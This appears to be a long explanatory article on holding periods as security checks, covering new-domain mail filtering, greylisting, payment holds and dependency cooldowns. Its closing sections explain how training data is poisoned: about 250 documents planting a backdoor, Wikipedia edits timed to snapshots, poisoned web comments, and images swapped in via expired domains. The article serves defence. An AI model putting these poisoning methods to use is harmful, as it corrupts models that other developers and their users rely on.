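Passing the first anniversary is much stronger evidence that a domain is honest than passing the first 60 days, because the owner has to pay again and criminals rarely do. About three quarters of .com and .net domains renew each year, but after a wave of malicious registrations the renewal rate fell to 3.1% for .pink and 4.6% for .loan. If half of honest new domains renew and 3% of malicious ones do, a domain with a 14.9% chance of being malicious before the anniversary has about a 1% chance after it. This works only while few criminals pay to age a domain or buy an old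 one.

### The cost to honest newcomers

Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) for the preceding six months notes that "a new domain is not a bad domain per se", and Interisle's figures support this. A rule that blocked each new generic domain for a day would have blocked 68 to 76 million non-malicious domains in 2025, or four to nine for each malicious one.

Most of those owners would never notice, because many domains go unused. Szurdi, Ramesh and colleagues found in *Not What It Used To Be* that 17% of domains under the oldest generic endings were parked (showing only a placeholder page), compared with 40% under the newest. The burden is on people who start using a domain immediately, like the blogger whose test messages were stopped by the Spamhaus block.

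With four to nine honest domains for each malicious one, a block is worthwhile if it prevents more than four to nine times as much harm per malicious domain as it causes per honest domain. Delaying a new firm's email by a day usually does little harm, and one stolen bank login can cost thousands of dollars, so the one-day rule is easy to defend even if only a minority of criminals would have attacked that day.

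A 30-day block is much harder to justify. It would cover more attacks, since half of the attacker-registered phishing domains that Lim and colleagues studied reached a blocklist within 16.3 days. But a business that can't email its customers for a month may lose them, and criminals would have a strong incentive to buy names a month ahead. It makes more sense to inspect a domain more closely in its first weeks than to refuse its mail. Palo Alto Networks, the security company whose data Szurdi and colleagues used, re-examines new domains after one, three, seven and 32 days.

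### Whether age helps a filter that knows more

Many filters use a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort domains into malicious and harmless. Age is nearly always one of the many features it weighs. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026) describes age as one of the predictors that researchers most consistently rank as strong. *LOKI* (2025), a system for finding scam websites, combines age with the time left until the registration expires, the registrar's name and country, whether the registrar is cheap, and whether the owner has hidden their contact details.

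A feature can be a strong predictor on its own and still add little when combined with others. The direct way to test this for age is to train the same classifier with and without it and compare the errors. There are good reasons to expect a smaller difference than age's reputation as a predictor suggests.

Other features already carry some of the same information as a domain's age. Szurdi and colleagues found that 3.8% of domains under the oldest generic endings were malicious in September 2025, compared with 23.8% under endings that opened to the public from 2021 onwards. No domain under those newest endings can be more than a few years old. A classifier that uses the ending therefore already has some information about age, and some of the apparent effect of a bad ending may come from its domains being new.

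Researchers also often use age to decide which training examples are malicious. Interisle treats a blocklisted domain as maliciously registered if it was under 90 days old at listing, and Nosyk and colleagues kept only such domains. A classifier trained on examples chosen this way will learn that malicious domains are young, whether or not that is generally true. It may do badly on the cases the rule left out, such as domains a criminal had held for a year.

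The study by Nosyk and colleagues partly tests what can distinguish malicious domains when age cannot. They compared phishing domains with legitimate domains registered during the same months, so the two groups were about equally old. Two of the features they tested still helped tell the groups apart. A $10 discount on registration was associated with about 14% higher odds that a domain was malicious, and restrictions on who may register were associated with about 19% lower odds. Both effects are modest, and price and payment method made no reliable difference.

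But their model left out the clues that seem most useful on the first day. Mashood and Nabeel found that 77.9% of attacker-created domains belonged to batches of at least five registered through the same registrar on the same day. The largest batch had 2,168 names. When one domain in such a batch turns out to be malicious, a filter can act against the others at once, however old they are. This suggests that age is most useful when a domain belongs to no known batch and has no record of its own.

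### Greylisting when spammers retry

Greylisting applies a holding period to a particular sender and recipient instead of a whole domain. With a minimum wait of 30 minutes, delivery attempts at 9:00 and 9:10 fail, and a third at 9:40 goes on to the ordinary spam checks. The message is 40 minutes late instead of 30 because the sender's software sets the retry times. The receiving server keeps its record of the pair for some weeks, so later messages from that sender to that recipient arrive without delay.

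A retry is stronger evidence that a message is legitimate when fewer spammers retry. If 90% of spam attempts and 2% of legitimate ones are never retried, a successful retry cuts the odds that a message is spam almost tenfold. If spammers retry as often as legitimate senders, a retry doesn't change the odds.

Spammers can retry delivery with little effort. Ordinary mail software retries automatically, and large mail providers do the same for spam sent from hijacked accounts. Greylisting has therefore lost much of its original advantage against spammers who adapt.

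Counting the senders who never retry overstates how well greylisting still works, because the count includes legitimate senders who gave up. Greylisting usually refuses a message before its text arrives, so a mail administrator can't tell from the server's records whether an abandoned attempt was spam or a lost invoice. For a fairer test, the administrator could switch greylisting off for a random share of unfamiliar senders and compare how much spam and how much wanted mail gets through with and without it.

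Half an hour is also rarely enough time for a blocklist to add a phishing domain. Lim and colleagues compared several blocklists with the one that usually listed domains first, and four of the others took a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days longer to add the same domain. Lists of spamming servers may be updated faster. Because greylisting delays mail, it seems sensible to use it only on senders that already look doubtful.

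### The age of accounts

Shops, banks and online platforms use the age of an account much as mail filters use the age of a domain. A new account has no history, and a criminal can open another after losing one. Nosyk and colleagues came across such a rule by accident while testing how registrars handle suspicious names. One registrar refused to let a new account add a name like "facebook-login-page" to the shopping cart and told the customer to contact support, but it let an older account add the name. The researchers suspect the registrar was guarding against attackers who open many accounts.

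The rule spares established customers, but it is odd in this case because the name looks just as much like a phishing site no matter who buys it. An account's age is some evidence about its owner, but a criminal who has taken over or bought an old account also benefits from its age.

Other rules require a track record. GoDaddy, a large registrar, began requiring customers to hold at least 50 domains before their programs could automatically check which names are available. Nosyk and colleagues note that the effect on abuse is still unknown. The requirement may not reduce abuse, since criminals who register hundreds of names in a day would meet it sooner than almost any honest customer. Two registrars did the opposite and offered certain discounts only to new customers, which rewards a criminal for opening a new account each time.

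Exposure matters more than calendar age here too. Fifty undisputed purchases in two months are better evidence of honesty than three years of holding an account without buying anything. The most recent purchases shouldn't count for much yet, though, because fraud reports can arrive weeks after a payment.

### Holding suspicious payments

A payment hold is easier to justify than a block on new domains, because money sent to a fraudster is often impossible to recover. Typically, the customer makes the payment willingly, believing that the fraudster is a bank, a builder or a romantic partner. The customer's bank may see only that the payment is unusually large or that the customer has never paid this recipient before.

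British banks normally have to deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. The bank must use the time to investigate, tell the customer about the delay, and cover any interest or charges it causes. Unlike a rule that holds back every new domain, the regulations do not let banks delay a payment only because the customer has never paid the recipient before, so most honest first payments go through at the usual speed.

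When a bank holds a suspicious payment, the investigation matters more than the delay. If the bank doesn't call the victim, a victim who still believes the fraudster's story loses the money a few days later. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £2,000 each, 100 of them fraudulent, and its calls persuade half of the victims to cancel. The holds save £100,000 and delay 900 honest payments, so they are worthwhile if each delay costs the customer less than about £111. If the bank chose which payments to hold more accurately, so that half were fraudulent, the break-even cost would rise to £1,000.

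National fraud figures are a poor way to judge the British rule because another change came just over three weeks before it took effect. On October 7, 2024, banks became responsible for reimbursing most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, which gave them a strong reason to stop more payments whether or not they could hold them longer. A fall in losses after October 2024 could come from either change. Banks could separate the two effects by comparing similar suspicious payments with and without the longer hold. They could also count how many honest customers each hold delayed.

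## Waiting before installing new software releases

Software teams that use a holding period delay every new release, even though nearly all are legitimate, because a malicious one can do its damage within minutes. British banks, by contrast, may hold a payment only when they have grounds to suspect fraud.

### How a malicious release spreads

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone tricked one package maintainer into giving up a login. The attacker then published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. The altered code changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside any browser application that loaded it. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, removed the bad versions after about two hours.

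Two hours is long enough because most of the steps between publication and installation are automatic. A project usually lists the packages it needs with a range of acceptable versions, such as 1.0.0 or any later version that begins with 1. Unless the project has a file that fixes exact versions, its package manager downloads the newest version in the range, along with everything that version depends on. For projects that fix their versions, update tools such as GitHub's Dependabot look for new releases and propose each one as a change. Many projects test these proposals automatically, which means installing the new release. Aikido, a security company, points out that npm packages can run code during installation, so a malicious package can steal passwords before anybody reviews the update.

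According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), half of the organisations in the study used at least one package version within a day of its release.

### How a minimum release age works

Programmers call a holding period for packages a cooldown or a minimum release age. Suppose a project accepts any 1.x version of a package. Version 1.8.0 is three weeks old, and version 1.8.1 came out two hours ago. With a minimum release age of seven days, the package manager uses the registry's publication dates to exclude versions less than seven days old, then installs the newest one left, 1.8.0. It applies the same rule to the packages that 1.8.0 depends on. If the registry removes 1.8.1 within the week, the project never installs it. Otherwise, 1.8.1 becomes eligible a week after publication.

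The waiting period doesn't block every new release. If every version in the range is too new, pnpm's one-day default still allows one to be installed, as Santos-Grueiro explains in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026). In recent versions of pnpm, the installation fails instead if users set the period themselves. Dependabot's delay applies only to changes that Dependabot proposes, so a programmer who types an install command by hand can still get a version that is ten minutes old.

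The rule also assumes that a version's contents can't change after publication. That isn't always true of the shared scripts that many projects use to build and test their code on GitHub. The owner of a script can move an old version label to new code, so the code may be newer than its label. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists movable labels among the causes of the attack on one such script, tj-actions/changed-files.

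### How quickly people find malicious releases

Much of the recent enthusiasm for waiting comes from a November 2025 post by the programmer William Woodruff, which Willison (2025) recommended to readers. Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight of them could do harm for less than a week. A seven-day wait would have stopped those eight, and a 14-day wait would have stopped nine.

In a critical reply, *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) goes through nine cases by name, including chalk, the build tool Nx and the image-recognition library Ultralytics. These were known incidents, not a random sample, so they leave out any attack that nobody has discovered. People also probably notice attacks on famous packages fastest. Woodruff called the ten cases a "very small sample set". Even if they had been a random sample, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere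 from about 44% to 97%. The ten cases are good evidence that many attacks are short, but they can't establish that a week's wait stops 80% of them.

Santos-Grueiro assembled two larger samples. The first contains 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours. The second is a census of 4,229 malicious versions of existing npm packages, for which Santos-Grueiro used the time to a public warning as a proxy for the time to removal.

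| Holding period | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | npm versions with a public warning by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |
| 365 days | 40 | over 99% |

The 41 releases are weaker evidence than they seem, because releases from the same attack tend to disappear together. A one-day wait would have kept out every malicious release in 10 of the 12 attacks, and a seven-day wait would have done so in 11. The census is much broader and probably understates how well waiting works, since warnings often come out after the registry has removed a version. However, it also omits malicious releases that nobody has found yet.

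Both samples suggest that most of the benefit of waiting a week comes on the first day. In the census, people had published warnings about 76% of the versions by the end of that day. During the rest of the week, only about 6% of the remaining versions received a warning each day. The simple waiting formula assumes a constant detection rate, so it fits poorly here, as it did for new domains.

The attacks of 2026 were also short. On March 31 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and Datadog says they were discovered roughly three hours after release. Two bad versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models, were online for about 40 minutes, according to a LiteLLM incident report cited by Secureframe. Risky Bulletin reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, advised developers to wait at least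 three hours. Even a wait that short would have stopped some attacks of this kind, but it would have missed about half of the 41 releases, since the median was 3.1 hours.

Detection used to be far slower. *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, a 2020 review of malicious packages published from 2015 to 2019, found that they had been available for a median of 67 days and a mean of 209 before anyone reported them publicly. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found 339 new malicious packages, 20% of which had survived for more than 400 days. The comparison with recent attacks isn't exact, because many of the older packages were obscure imitations of popular ones, and fewer people examine obscure packages. Even so, a seven-day wait would have given little protection against most of the older packages.

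### How waiting became a default

Waiting periods for new releases began as protection against ordinary faults. Renovate, an update tool, offered one in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, and withdrawing one could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main reason in 2025, and within about six months most of the large JavaScript and Python tools had a waiting-period setting.

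| Tool | Setting available from | Length | What can skip the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | July 2025 | Three days by default since July 2026 | Security updates and listed packages |
| pnpm | September 2025 | One day by default since version 11 | Listed packages |
| Yarn | September 2025 | User's choice | Listed packages |
| uv | December 2025 | User's choice | Packages with their own setting |
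| npm | February 2026 | User's choice | Listed packages, in later versions |

Python's standard installer, pip, accepted a fixed cut-off date from January 2026 and a rolling period a few months later. The main Ruby tool followed in June. Dependabot's change in July probably matters most because it covers projects whose owners never thought about whether to wait. Willison (2026) recorded that change in *dependency-cooldowns*, based on GitHub's announcement.

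*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them (9%) had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026. None of the 135 had abandoned it completely. Seven days was by far the most common length.

The popularity of seven days is weak evidence that it is the right waiting period. Of the 92 projects whose reasons Tanaka and colleagues could identify, 43 were responding to an automatic security checker such as zizmor, which by default flags any period shorter than seven days. After a review of 21 well-known incidents, GitHub chose a three-day wait, reasoning that this outlasts most attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. In Santos-Grueiro's census, extending the wait from three days to seven gains at most seven percentage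 points, because that is the whole gain between day one and day seven.

### If everyone waits, who finds the fault?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to waiting on moral grounds, because people who wait rely on others, who never agreed to be testers, to install a bad release first, get hacked and raise the alarm. The essay also makes the practical objection that if everyone waits a week, the alarm may come a week later.

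The usual reply is that security companies and maintainers report attacks, rather than victims, so detection doesn't depend on anyone else installing the package. Security companies scan new releases and want the publicity of being first to report an attack, as a commenter argued in the forum thread *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*. A maintainer may also notice a release that they didn't make.

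Scanners can find malicious packages by themselves. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scanner that examined all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI, the main Python registry, over about five weeks. It flagged 144 packages, human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, and PyPI removed 109 after receiving the reports. The scanner in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day. But neither count includes malicious packages the scanner missed, so these trials don't show what share of attacks scanners would catch if nobody else were exposed.

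The public accounts of individual attacks don't settle this either. GitHub credits "the community" with catching the altered chalk versions, which could mean a scanner, a maintainer or a victim. A user who had noticed slow logins discovered the backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a forum user called yossarian, who appears to be Woodruff, conceded that the figures from past attacks are biased, because attackers had no reason then to plan around a wait. The same user described widespread waiting as a test of the scanning companies' claim that they can find attacks before anyone suffers harm.

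Suppose scanners and maintainers would find 60% of malicious releases within a week, and early victims would reveal another 30%. If only a few people wait that long, they avoid 90% of the attacks. If everyone waits, they avoid only 60%, and the other 40% reach everyone at about the same time. The objection therefore lowers the estimated benefit of waiting, but in this example everyone waiting would still be much better than everyone installing immediately, unless the simultaneous damage from the undetected releases were very large.

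Dependabot's new default makes the objection easier to check. If early victims had been detecting most malicious releases, those releases should stay online longer after July 2026 than before. A longer time online would not be conclusive, since attackers can also learn to delay their malicious code until the wait is over.

The essay instead proposes that registries hold each new release in a queue for a few days before anyone can install it in the normal way. During that time, scanners could examine the release, volunteers could try it, and the registry could tell every maintainer of the package that it was coming. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue at the registry would protect people who have never heard of the setting and end the reliance on unwitting testers. Its main drawback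 is that someone at the registry would have to decide which urgent releases may skip the queue.

### When the new release is a security fix

Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, recommends a seven-day wait and describes it as free. The setting is free, but waiting can delay fixes for flaws that attackers are already using. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, was the most targeted vulnerability of 2025 even though it was disclosed only in December. That is an extreme case, but waiting a week to install the fix could have been disastrous.

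Most tools therefore let urgent fixes through. When someone publishes a security advisory, a public notice that names the flaw and the repaired version, Dependabot proposes that version immediately. It also turns off any waiting period in pnpm or Yarn that would block the update. Tools without an automatic exemption usually let the user set the wait to zero for one installation.

This works only if the advisory exists. Developers often release a fix before they disclose the flaw, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, found that projects usually miss this opportunity because they adopt such fixes through routine updates. Dependabot treats a fix without an advisory as an ordinary release and delays it for three days. The delay makes little difference to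 projects that already update slowly, but it leaves those that used to install every release immediately exposed for longer.

Waiting is worthwhile if it avoids more risk from malicious releases than it adds by delaying security fixes. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, a short wait avoids 80% of these, and one release in 100 contains an unannounced security fix. If a successful attack does the same harm either way, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance that someone exploits the unfixed flaw during the wait is below 0.8%. The chance seems likely to be that low for an obscure, unannounced flaw, but very unlikely to be for a flaw like React2Shell after disclosure, so the exemption for announced flaws is essential.

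insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could exploit the exemption by reporting a flaw in an older version, so that tools install the malicious "fix" without waiting. yossarian answers that a maintainer has to approve an advisory on GitHub, which makes this difficult unless the attacker has fully taken over the maintainer's accounts. In six of the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the attacker had only a token for publishing packages, which would not have been enough to approve an advisory.

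### The case against relying on waiting

Some security companies argue that waiting is a poor substitute for inspection. *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, published by Sonatype, recommends a "repository firewall", which quarantines suspicious releases and lets the others through as soon as they seem safe. Sonatype sells this kind of product, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though it also recommends short waiting periods. Delaying thousands of safe releases is indeed wasteful if a scanner can pick out the bad ones, but a scanner that must decide within minutes has less evidence than one that can use three days of other people's findings. Aikido warns that packages run code as soon as someone installs them. If anything, this supports waiting, since even very fast detection comes too late for the first people to install.

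insanitybit would rather limit what a package can do. Most of the attacks stole passwords or keys during installation, and a package rarely needs to read every file on the computer or contact arbitrary internet addresses. A package manager that blocked both would protect users on the first day, and would still protect them if the malicious code stayed inactive for a month. It would have done less against the altered chalk versions, which did their harm later, in people's browsers.

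Package managers can also check where a release came from. Many projects publish through an automatic process that leaves a signed record of how it built the package, and an attacker who publishes with a stolen password often leaves none. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses a release with a weaker record than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule flags 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait would not reliably have kept out. However, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding a record of their own.

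The rule also blocks legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro applied it while installing the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages, 16 installations failed, 14 of them because a maintainer had published one security fix by hand in 2023. Skipping the check for releases more than seven days old prevented all 16 failures. The check still applied to 16 of the 17 flagged malicious releases, because registries had removed those 16 within a week.

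## Holding text and images before they enter a training set

When a registry removes a malicious package, anyone who waited never installs it. Removing bad text from a web page does much less good once somebody has copied the page into a training set, because the copy keeps the bad text and developers may train models on it for years.

Poisoning means deliberately placing harmful material in training data. An attacker might want a model to recommend a particular company, or to have a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes it misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that only about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset.

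### How a deleted edit survives in a dataset

The best-studied example is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and many developers train on. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a dataset. But Wikipedia offers developers regularly scheduled copies of every article, called snapshots, instead of letting them scrape the live site.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could exploit this schedule. At the time, the snapshot software read articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and edit that article shortly before. Editors might remove the edit ten minutes later, but the snapshot would keep it permanently.

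Carlini and colleagues made no edits and used only public records. They could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot software would reach an article. About 32% of reversions (edits that undo an earlier edit) came more than an hour after the original edit. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned at least 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could edit millions of articles in a day without running into Wikipedia's rate limits and bans. The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds, about one in 15. An attacker interested in one article could improve those odds by trying again after each reversion.

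### Holding the snapshot while editors check it

The attack works because the software copies an article before anyone has had time to check the latest edit. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hold each snapshot for longer than the detection delay and apply any reversions trusted editors made in the meantime.

Suppose someone adds a false date of death to an article at 11:50, the software copies the article at noon, and a trusted editor undoes the change at 12:10. If Wikimedia holds the snapshot for a day and applies trusted editors' reversions to it, the released version won't contain the false date. Other edits made after noon wait for the next snapshot, so an attacker can't use the holding period to add something else. The reversions must come from trusted editors because otherwise an attacker could spend the day deleting accurate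 text.

On English Wikipedia, lengthening the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of reversions caught from 50% to 90%, a fivefold reduction in the bad edits that get through. These percentages only cover edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they leave out vandalism that nobody has noticed.

If a backdoor takes about 250 documents, the attack's success also depends on how many poisoned articles the attacker starts with. Catching 90% of 2,000 articles leaves 200, which may be too few, but catching 90% of 5,000 leaves 500. The holding period means the attacker has to plant more articles, but it doesn't rule out the attack.

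Carlini and colleagues also suggest reading the articles in random order. An attacker who can't predict when the software will reach an article has to keep the bad edit in place all day. They estimate that bad edits take 2.5 hours to detect on average, and calculate that spreading the snapshot randomly over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. Random ordering doesn't delay the release, but it works less well if an attacker uses several accounts to restore the edit whenever editors remove it. A holding period works better in that case because a single trusted reversion during the day is enough to keep the edit out.

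More recent figures suggest that reversions are slower than Carlini and colleagues estimated. In *Spike*, a 2026 discussion on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, staff found that editors had made 78% of reversions on Wikipedias since 2020 within 48 hours, by the more reliable of two measures. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reports a similar share for newcomers, with 12,666 of 16,381 reverted edits (about 77%) undone within 48 hours.

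Part of the gap arises because Carlini and colleagues assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which makes reversions look faster than they are. But a participant in the Wikimedia discussion points out that late reversions usually reflect a change in norms or context. For example, years after editors had added links between language editions, others removed them in bulk because a sister project, Wikidata, now stored them. If most late reversions are like this, a one-day hold may catch close to 90% of malicious edits after all.

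### Pages that nobody checks

Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could get around a hold by choosing articles with little activity, or by making changes that look valid to a human reader and affect only what a model learns.

Citations of retracted papers show how long a plausible error can last. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 such citations on English Wikipedia. For 71.6% of them, the article needed correcting, and those citations lasted a median of 3.68 years. If the detection rate were constant, a one-day hold would catch about 0.05% of them and a 30-day hold about 1.5%.

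These were honest mistakes, and editors had added most of the citations before the journal retracted the paper. But a careful attacker's work could look much the same, with a believable claim and a real reference. Corrections tended to come sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged the citation. For errors of this kind, better checking is far more promising than waiting longer.

Smaller language editions of Wikipedia are often easier to poison. Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other languages and found success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with higher rates than English in 22 of them. The main reason was that their snapshots were shorter and more predictable, which a holding period would fix. But a hold that relies on trusted editors won't help if those editors let misinformation persist. Shi and colleagues cite research by Kharazian and colleagues showing that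 this can happen when a few users gain control of a small edition.

Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text. They investigated whether an attacker could use the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 72% of test comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages that could carry an attacker's comment into a training set, roughly twice Wikipedia's share.

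Graf and colleagues placed their test comments in saved copies of pages, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators who would have deleted such comments from a live site. A dataset builder could take advantage of moderation by saving each page twice, a month apart, and dropping any text that had disappeared in between. But on an abandoned blog nobody deletes comments, so a poisoned one would pass this test however long the builder waited.

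It is also unclear how much such comments would affect a large model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, and the models' output came to favour it too. Training the models to follow instructions afterwards weakened this bias, especially in the larger ones. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one about eleven times its size kept less than 15%.

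### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. The foundation has since redesigned its snapshots, but for other reasons. The goals in its earlier plan on Wikimedia Phabricator were to make maintenance easier and to halve the time it takes to get a monthly snapshot. The announced changes include neither a holding period nor a random order. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), the foundation introduced a new export process in January 2026 and dropped the mid-month snapshot. This gives an attacker half as many opportunities, but a poisoned snapshot now stays the latest one for longer.

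Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, began supplying a score in 2024 for the risk that editors will revert a given version of an article, according to its *API Changelog*. A developer could use the score to check versions and hold back only the doubtful ones, much as British banks hold only suspicious payments.

Developers can apply a holding period without waiting for Wikimedia to add one, because Wikimedia also publishes articles' past versions. For each article, a developer could take the newest version that went a week without being reverted. On heavily edited articles, few complete versions last that long, so judging each passage separately makes more sense.

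### Text that survives many edits

WikiTrust, a system that Adler and de Alfaro described in 2007, evaluates text by whether later editors keep it. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) explains that authors gain reputation when other editors leave their work in place, and lose reputation when editors with high reputations quickly remove that work. The system then rates each passage using its history and its authors' reputations.

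WikiTrust calculates how much of an edit survives the article's next six revisions, according to *Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015). Six revisions may take an hour on an article about a football final and five years on one about a village, so counting revisions is much closer to measuring exposure than counting days is. *HelloFresh* (2024), which uses real edits to test language models, accepts an edit only if the paragraph stays unchanged through a number of unrelated edits to the article. The required number is higher for longer articles.

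*Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023), a systematic review, found that most methods that score quality with a formula use text survival. But text can survive an edit without being checked, because an editor who fixes a spelling mistake in one paragraph may never have read the next one.

Survival is also common. *WPTokens* (2026) traced the French Wikipedia from 2001 to April 2026 and found that 60.6% of all sentences were still there at the end, excluding reverted edits. That figure is little evidence of quality without a survival rate for bad sentences to compare it with. Shi and colleagues found that citations of retracted papers lasted longer when many other scientists had cited the paper. Text that looks authoritative may survive because editors hesitate to challenge it.

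Wikipedia applies a similar test to accounts. On the English edition, an account must generally be four days old and have made ten edits before it can change lightly protected pages. For some of the most disputed topics, the requirement is 30 days and 500 edits. The edit requirement gives other editors some chance to review an account's work, but ten small corrections are easy to make, and some newcomers whose edits are reverted are harmless. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* found that, of newcomers' edits reverted within 48 hours, the newcomers had undone about 11% themselves, mostly small mistakes and tests. Wikipedia could test the ten-edit threshold by comparing reversion rates on unprotected pages for accounts just below and just above it.

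### Lists of web addresses become less safe with age

A snapshot at least stays the same after its release. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing billions of images would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy rules. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes when the list is already years old.

In the meantime, some of the domains expire and anyone can buy them. A new owner can put a different image at the old address, and the list won't show the change. This is a case for a clock reset, because an image at a ten-year-old address may have been put there this morning. Waiting before downloading increases the risk, because more domains can expire.

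Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was on expired domains.

| Year of release | Datasets | Share of data on expired domains |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | PubFig | 6.48% |
| 2014 | FaceScrub | 4.51% |
| 2015 | VGG Face | 3.70% |
| 2018 | CC-3M | 1.04% |
| 2021 | LAION-400M, Conceptual 12M | 0.71% and 1.19% |
| 2022 | Three LAION datasets, COYO-700M | 0.29% to 1.51% |
| 2023 | MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 0.09% to 0.24% |

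The table compares different datasets, not one dataset over time, and the three oldest contain only photographs of faces, which may come from less durable websites. The trend is still what one would expect. Even a new list can contain expired domains because compiling it takes time. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of its images.

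In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images, or about 40,000, for $60. Far fewer images are enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. The model then misidentified a chosen image in 60% of their trials.

People were also still downloading these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests to them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

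### Checking that an image has not changed

A cryptographic hash lets developers detect images that have changed since they were collected. The hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a completely different string. The dataset builder hashes each image when first collecting it and publishes the hashes with the list. Developers recalculate the hash after downloading and discard any image that doesn't match. With a good hash function, an attacker has no practical way to make a different image that passes.

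A matching hash shows only that the image is the one the builder collected, so an image that was already poisoned will still match. The builder also has to calculate the hashes early, because a hash made three years later records whatever is at the address by then.

The main drawback is that harmless changes also cause a mismatch. Websites resize images, compress them again or replace them with better copies. CC-3M originally had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online when Carlini and colleagues downloaded it again in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched the 2018 originals, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what remained.

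Nearly all of the discarded images must have been harmless, because only about 34,000 images in CC-3M were on expired domains. Even if an attacker had bought all those domains, the check would have discarded around 50 harmless images for each poisoned one. That ratio would be terrible for a mail filter because honest senders would suffer, but no sender is harmed when a developer drops an image. Developers with billions of images may accept the loss, although it could tilt their data toward websites that nobody updates. A looser hash allows for resizing and similar changes, but attackers can design images to fool it.

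Dataset builders have done more about this than Wikimedia has about snapshots. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But the three 2023 datasets in the table had no hashes, even though they came out after the first version of the research. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still says that securing datasets of this size "will need to become a priority".

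### Text from before ChatGPT

Some developers also want old text because people probably wrote it. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and machine-written text has since spread across the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages that a public web archive had saved between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

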